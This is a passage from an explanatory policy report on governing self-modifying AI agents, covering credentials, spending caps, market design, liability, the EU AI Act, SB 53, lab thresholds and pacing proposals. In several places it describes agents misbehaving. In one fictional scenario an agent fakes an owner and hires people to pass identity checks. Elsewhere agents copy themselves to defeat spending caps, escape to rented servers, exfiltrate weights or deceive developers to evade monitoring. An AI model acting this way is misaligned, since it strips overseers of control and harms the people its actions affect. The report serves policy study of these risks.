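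An agent can gain new powers even if it hasn't changed. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an unchanged tool that creates a new account or server when the agent uses it. A service that checks only the agent's version would miss this, so somebody also has to limit what the agent can acquire.

### The state of agent standards

Version-linked credentials would be much more useful if many suppliers accepted the same ones. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. These preparatory steps didn't require suppliers to do anything.

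Other proposals build on widely used login systems. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would extend one of them to carry information about an agent and evidence about the software it runs. *Agent Authenticator* adds keys stored in hardware and permissions signed by a person. It is designed to work with existing systems, so companies could adopt it gradually.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace each important action by an agent to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

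### Partly sealed markets

Suppliers can refuse individual agents, and market designers can limit how far trouble in a market spreads. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money, with some human oversight. For example, an exchange might convert no more than $1,000 a day for each owner. If a pricing fault emptied thousands of agents' accounts overnight, most of the loss would stay inside the agents' market. The limit would also slow a self-funding agent trying to spend its earnings on outside servers.

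They also suggest using several currencies for different communities or purposes, so that one could fail without bringing down the rest. Some of these currencies could be tied to shared computing, which would let a community influence who gets to use that computing.

Agents could need signed credentials to enter such a market, such as a marketplace's confirmation of their completed sales. A buyer can check the signature but still has to trust the marketplace. Regulators could cancel the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to trade with unregistered ones. Where every person is entitled to a share of something, the rules could require proof that each claim is made on behalf of a different real person.

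Hu and Fangting use a fictional 2035 standard that requires every agent to have a human owner to explore how such a rule might fail. In the last stage of their scenario, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and invents an owner with perfect paperwork. Stricter checks make a verified identity more valuable, which increases the reward for faking one. The scenario is speculative, but the cheap fake reviews on ERC-8004 make the concern plausible.

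A partly sealed market would also leak, because owners could privately sell each other agent currency for cash, and they would want to do so more as the currency became more useful. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing such markets in small supervised trials before anyone relies on them, for example by using one to manage a university campus's energy use.

### Spending caps and trading halts

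A spending cap is much stronger if a bank or payment service enforces it than if the agent's own software does. With an outside cap of $50 a day, an agent that starts wasting money can lose at most $250 in five days. But the cap doesn't limit the damage that the agent's insecure code does to clients.

Copying can defeat a cap that applies to each agent separately. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the limit, the pair can spend 200. Their system instead makes the successors divide whatever remains:

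- If the parent has spent 40 of its 100 units, its two successors share 60.
- If the owner restores an old version, it doesn't get back money that later versions have spent.
- If the owner cancels a parent's permission, every descendant that depends on it loses the permission too, including copies that were offline at the time.

Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold as long as every payment goes through a service that the agent can't bypass. Their prototype, tested with an edited tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine, made the right decision in all 32 test cases. But the prototype doesn't check callers' digital signatures, and an agent with the keys to a separate wallet could avoid the system.

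Trading halts deal with sudden failures. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated traders helped cause American share prices to collapse within minutes. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated monitors watch agent markets continuously and pass suspicious cases to a second system, which could temporarily freeze an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. People would review only the hardest cases.

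A halt gives human reviewers time to catch up, but it also stops honest agents from working, and someone might trigger one to hurt a competitor. A halt would do little about gradual harm. The sellers in Tian's simulated markets kept their prices steadily high, which a monitor that checks for sudden changes might miss.

### Deposits, insurance and liability

Caps and halts limit harm, while deposits and liability give owners a reason to prevent it. The owner who ignored a 5 per cent risk of serious damage did so because pausing the agent would have cost $200. If the owner stood to lose more than $4,000 from that damage, the expected loss would exceed $200 and pausing would be cheaper. A deposit of that size that victims could claim from would therefore change the decision, even if nobody could find the owner afterwards.

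Insurance would spare the owner from setting aside so much money. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent and could charge less for one with good safeguards. But an agent that keeps rewriting itself may soon differ from the one inspected, so the policy might have to lapse after major changes, as a version-linked credential does. Full coverage would also give owners less reason to be careful, so insurers usually make policyholders pay part of any loss.

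Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could require a self-sovereign agent to carry insurance or post a bond, and could let courts seize its funds. They warn against giving agents full legal personhood, because people might use it to avoid responsibility for harm. They would therefore keep some liability for anyone who helps deploy an agent or profits from it, especially if required safeguards are missing.

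Tomašev and colleagues favour treating a group of coordinated agents as a single accountable entity, somewhat like a company. This would help when nobody can tell which agent caused the harm. But victims would get no compensation if the group had no money, so the rules also need to require deposits or make people liable for the harm.

### Payment rules with unintended effects

Any of these rules could also change which agents survive. In the market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues, a charge for each token made the surviving agents less accurate as a group, although the charge didn't depend on accuracy.

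A limit on computing could have a similar effect on the freelancing agent and its competitors. If testing code uses a quarter of an agent's computing, agents that skip the tests can finish more jobs within the limit. Deposits could favour agents whose mistakes are hard to trace, since their owners would rarely lose the money. Nobody has tested these predictions in a real market. A trial could check for such effects by measuring accuracy, honesty and security before and after a new rule, as well as whatever the rule is meant to control.

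### Privacy, small developers and escape

Checking an agent's version can reveal how it works. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* warns that the evidence used in such checks may expose sensitive details of an agent's infrastructure, and a company may not want competitors to know which tools it uses. Zero-knowledge proofs can help, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget. Zhou's more private check takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long as the basic one but still much less than a model takes to answer. It wouldn't prevent a central list of owners from leaking or from being used by a government to track the owners.

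Small developers would find deposits hardest to afford. At $4,000 per agent, a hobbyist with 20 agents would need $80,000, while a large company might hardly notice the expense. Deposits that rise with an agent's spending limit would be fairer, although an agent that spends almost nothing can still write dangerous code.

Having suppliers enforce the rules would also give them more power. If a few companies provided most of the models and servers, they could decide which agents were allowed to trade, and a company that sold its own agents could exclude rivals, citing safety as the reason. Letting independent bodies approve versions and hear appeals would reduce this risk, as would open standards, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend so that agents from any provider can find one another, negotiate and trade across platforms.

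Stricter rules give owners more reason to avoid them. An agent with a public-weight model, a server paid for in cryptocurrency and clients who don't ask questions could avoid most of these controls. It would have fewer clients and probably higher costs, so many owners would stay in the regulated market. Those with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave, and Qu and colleagues argue that even a few agents that are hard to shut down could do disproportionate harm.

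## Laws, company rules and proposals

Governments can fine an agent's owner or order the owner to compensate people. A cloud company can't do either, though it can stop serving the agent. But most government rules are written for products that stay the same until the maker releases a new version. A rule for agents that rewrite themselves is useful only if it covers changes after release and makes some person responsible for acting when a specified event occurs, and if somebody will notice that event.

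### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some of its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must check it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" after release makes a new assessment necessary. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if

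- the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

None of this applies yet. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. In most cases, a system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent released in early 2027 could therefore become subject to these duties by significantly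 redesigning itself in 2028.

Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Act has no equivalent rule for a system that modifies itself. The original provider probably remains responsible because it built a system that could modify itself, but it might argue that the customer made the change by switching on self-editing.

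### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way of handling planned changes. Since December 2022, the law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

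- A description of each change, specific enough to test, including whether the software will make it automatically.
- A protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination.

For example, a plan for software that detects strokes might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and release each update that still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in an independent set of scans. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new application.

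The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. For most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider does its own assessment, so nobody outside the company has to approve its planned changes.

### One trading agent under both rules

Suppose a brokerage's agent trades shares for customers and can retrain its forecasting models, write tools and edit its instructions. The agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because trading isn't among the listed uses. In that case, the rule on substantial modification wouldn't apply, however much the agent changed itself.

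If the agent also decides how much each customer may borrow, it is assessing people's creditworthiness, which is a listed use. The table shows how four of its edits might be treated. The FDA regulates only medical products, so the last column is based on a hypothetical financial regulator with a similar system.

| Edit | AI Act | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains its credit model each month, within documented limits | Planned, so no new assessment | Allowed if it passes the agreed tests |
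| Slightly changes the timing of its share orders | Unplanned, but probably doesn't affect compliance | Outside the plan, but needs approval only if it could significantly affect safety |
| Judges borrowers by their social media posts | Probably substantial, so a new assessment | Needs a new application |
| Starts screening job applicants | New purpose, so a new assessment | Needs a new application |

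Under either system, somebody has to classify an edit before it takes effect, so the brokerage would need to hold back any edit that isn't on the approved list.

Writing the list is harder, because each planned change must be specific enough to test. "Retrain the forecasts on the latest 90 days of prices" meets that requirement, but "write any tool that raises returns" doesn't. Planned-change rules therefore work much better for an agent that adjusts known settings than for one like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose useful edits nobody had listed beforehand.

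Ordinary financial regulation may handle this agent better than either system. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that financial regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, and suggests this as a model for AI. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. They also require a person chosen by the firm's senior management to authorise every substantial update to a trading algorithm. If the agent substantially rewrote its strategy overnight and used it the next morning without that approval, the brokerage would have broken the rule, even though no employee had written the update.

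A regulator could see from trading records that the agent's behaviour had changed, but would need the brokerage's files to prove that the agent's code had changed. The rule is also limited to investment firms, so it probably would not cover a person who uses an agent to trade cryptocurrency with their own savings.

### Duties on the companies that build models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines under them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, commits developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must consider capabilities that include automating AI research, self-replication and self-improvement. If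 a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, the developer must make a first report within five days of learning of it.

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Editing a scaffold involves no training, so an agent could rewrite all the software around its rented model without approaching that threshold.

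California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

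California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's law gives them 72 hours. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether a developer has to report such an incident could depend on how it judges its own agents' deception.

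These laws also provide little information about self-improvement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the early transparency laws don't focus on signs of progress in automating AI research. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* pointed out that no specific law limited what laboratories could do with systems produced by recursive self-improvement. It argued against setting standards at that point because policymakers probably couldn't design good ones.

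A developer can also meet a legal duty without changing how it works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy. He sees this as a warning that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much.

None of these laws would put duties on the freelancing agent's owner, who has never trained a model.

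### Company thresholds for automated research

The leading developers have written their own rules about automated AI research. Each sets a threshold and describes what the company should do on reaching it:

| Policy | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | A model could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI causes progress to double in speed | Planned monitoring, security work, alignment tests and risk reports |
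| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025: "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| The same framework: "Critical" | A model can fully automate AI research, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

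OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so its thresholds may change.

All these policies concern a laboratory's own research. They could affect the freelancing agent indirectly, by delaying the model it would rent, but they wouldn't restrict how it edits its scaffold.

Thresholds based on speed are hard to apply because a company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. But a threshold based only on full automation might be reached too late. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all the work.

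### How Anthropic met its threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out several conditions for Anthropic's speed threshold. The company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

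On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

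Relying on expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic expects to accelerate progress, by how much, or when.

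Even measurements of past progress can be disputed. Anthropic's August risk report estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A law that imposed heavy duties at exactly 2 would give companies a strong reason to choose a baseline that kept them just below it.

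An outside reviewer needs access to the company's data to narrow that choice. Anthropic could redact METR's review, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. In earlier versions of its policy, the company pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

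The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reasonable argument for this is that a developer that stops while others continue gives up influence and revenue, and the most advanced models then come from companies that may be less careful. The drawback is that each company can cite the others as a reason to continue, so reaching a threshold that matters to everyone may not cause anyone to stop.

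For this stage, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems, under the heading "eyes on everything". It also plans systematic alignment tests. Outsiders could check whether it publishes the promised reports, but not whether its monitoring would catch a system that was good at hiding such behaviour.

### Waiting periods and pacing

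In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on safety can keep up. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the main provisions:

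1. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they could advance their models further.

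The waiting period is the part aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems.

A simple calculation shows when such a wait would matter. Suppose that each model does all the work of building the next, and can't start until its waiting period ends. This is the most models the laboratory could build in a year:

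| Waiting period | If each model takes 60 days to build | If each model takes 7 days to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 52 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 17 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The rule restricts a fast loop much more than a slow one, which is an advantage if nobody knows how fast the loop will become. It would slow a laboratory less than the table suggests, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. It also wouldn't prevent a model from rewriting its scaffold every day once its wait was over.

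An embedded evaluator could detect some breaches by checking which models ran research jobs and when, but would find it harder to tell what the work was for. Hyperdimensional points out that research on interpretability (how models work inside) and alignment can also improve capabilities. A company might therefore describe a forbidden experiment as safety research, and that description might be partly true.

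Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but objects that testing and audits achieve little unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also says companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, an evaluator might never see the research jobs that broke the rule.

The Hyperdimensional essay supports audits, embedded evaluators and laws that keep people in control of AI development. But it opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because developers also depend on AI for security, monitoring and alignment research. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first.

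Other critics want much stricter limits. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. To enforce it, regulators would need a test to identify a forbidden system before it becomes too capable to control. Without one, a company might break the ban by training and using such a system in secret.

### What governments could measure

A law on recursive self-improvement would also have to define it. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Companies met the first definition years ago, but a company could avoid meeting the second by having one employee approve each new model.

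Measuring several kinds of automation would be more useful than looking for the moment when AI crosses a single threshold. In their October 2026 paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose policies intended to work well whether AI development is fast or slow. They find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. But they warn that research agents already have access to laboratories' most sensitive code and data, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence later models.

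A law could require laboratories to report the share of their research that AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, and how far improvements come from ideas that AI generated. Laboratories don't systematically report the last two now. An auditor could check the computing figure against server records. A company could manipulate the share of research more easily, by changing what it counts as research. The source of ideas would be hardest to verify, because an idea often passes back and forth between people and models.

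The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes preparing for limits on automated research without imposing them yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend first defining thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm, so they favour measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved less dangerous than expected.

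One proposal is to increase the budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Progress suggests at least $84 million a year. Another is technology that would let rivals verify each other's promises. This is a sensible priority because, without it, a regulator would have to take a company's word that it had switched its computers from one kind of research to another.

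### Evolvability assessments

Most of these proposals wouldn't help with an agent that changes through small edits and copies. Rana and Singh propose assessing whether an agent has a working evolutionary loop. Assessors would check for variation, heredity and selection, and for the ability to create copies and act on the outside world. The freelancing agent would have all five properties if it could start copies on other servers and its owner kept the most profitable ones.

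Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage, including its prompts, memories and tools. They would also set conditions for release. For example, the agent must not deploy itself without supervision or rent servers, and it must pass shutdown tests. The freelancing agent would not meet these conditions if it rented a server for a copy of itself.

This proposal fits self-modifying agents better than the AI Act does, because it applies to the scaffold and to what happens after copying. Outsiders can also detect some breaches, since a cloud company has a record of who rented a server even if the agent's owner doesn't. A missing lineage record is harder to find, because an inspector first has to know that the copy exists. The proposal also leaves open which agents are "high-impact", and a cheap agent run by a hobbyist might not qualify until it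 had many descendants.

Müller and colleagues support immediate regulation and cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious damage. They go further, arguing that policy should follow the worst outcome experts consider possible. Keeping lineage records is easy to defend as cost-effective, but a ban on useful agents would need stronger evidence about the danger and what people would lose.

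### International red lines

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have warned that autonomous replication and improvement could threaten humanity's survival, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. All three signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that proposed, as a red line, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, a broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026.

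The Beijing wording covers agents in markets as well as those in laboratories. It would forbid Automaton's design, which lets an agent edit its code and start child agents by itself. It is less clear whether the wording would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose researchers approved the experiment but not each edit. That depends on whether one approval can cover a series of changes, which planned-change rules must also specify.

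Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. Inspectors can count missiles and watch the factories that make them, and they might similarly monitor the largest training runs, which need huge data centres. But an agent's edit to itself may alter only a few hundred bytes on one rented server, so inspectors could not detect most breaches by market agents this way. A treaty could still oblige each country to regulate its cloud companies and investigate complaints.

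### Agents with no identifiable operator

If people find a harmful agent, the usual legal response is to look for the person or company behind it. Qu and colleagues cite a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 let a lawsuit against a chatbot's developers proceed after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product rather than as something that could itself be responsible.

The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They take account of a product's ability to keep learning after release, so self-modification doesn't automatically free a manufacturer from liability. The rules cover injury and some damage to property and data, but wouldn't compensate an investor whose agent made bad trades. A claim also requires a manufacturer, importer or other business that the victim can identify and sue.

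A self-funding agent may have no one who can be held liable for the harm it causes. Its owner might have died, used a false name or lost control of its keys. As the agent's descendants change and copy themselves, it also becomes harder to show that the person who wrote the first version caused the harm. Qu and colleagues point out that liability deters only people who expect a court to find them, and that someone who releases an agent for ideological or malicious reasons may not care.

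Suppose the brokerage's agent had escaped to another server, paid its own bills and kept trading after the brokerage closed. No supervisor would authorise its updates, no provider would reassess it, and no company would report an incident. The developer of its rented model might still exist, but the laws on model developers weren't written to make them supervise every customer's agent.

Governments could require an agent's suppliers, such as cloud and payment companies, to cut it off when nobody accepts responsibility for it. An unanswered legal notice would be a clear trigger, though someone falsely claiming to own the agent could respond to the notice. The agent might also run a model with public weights on a server in a country without such a law, where courts in other countries could not order its operator or supplier to switch it off.
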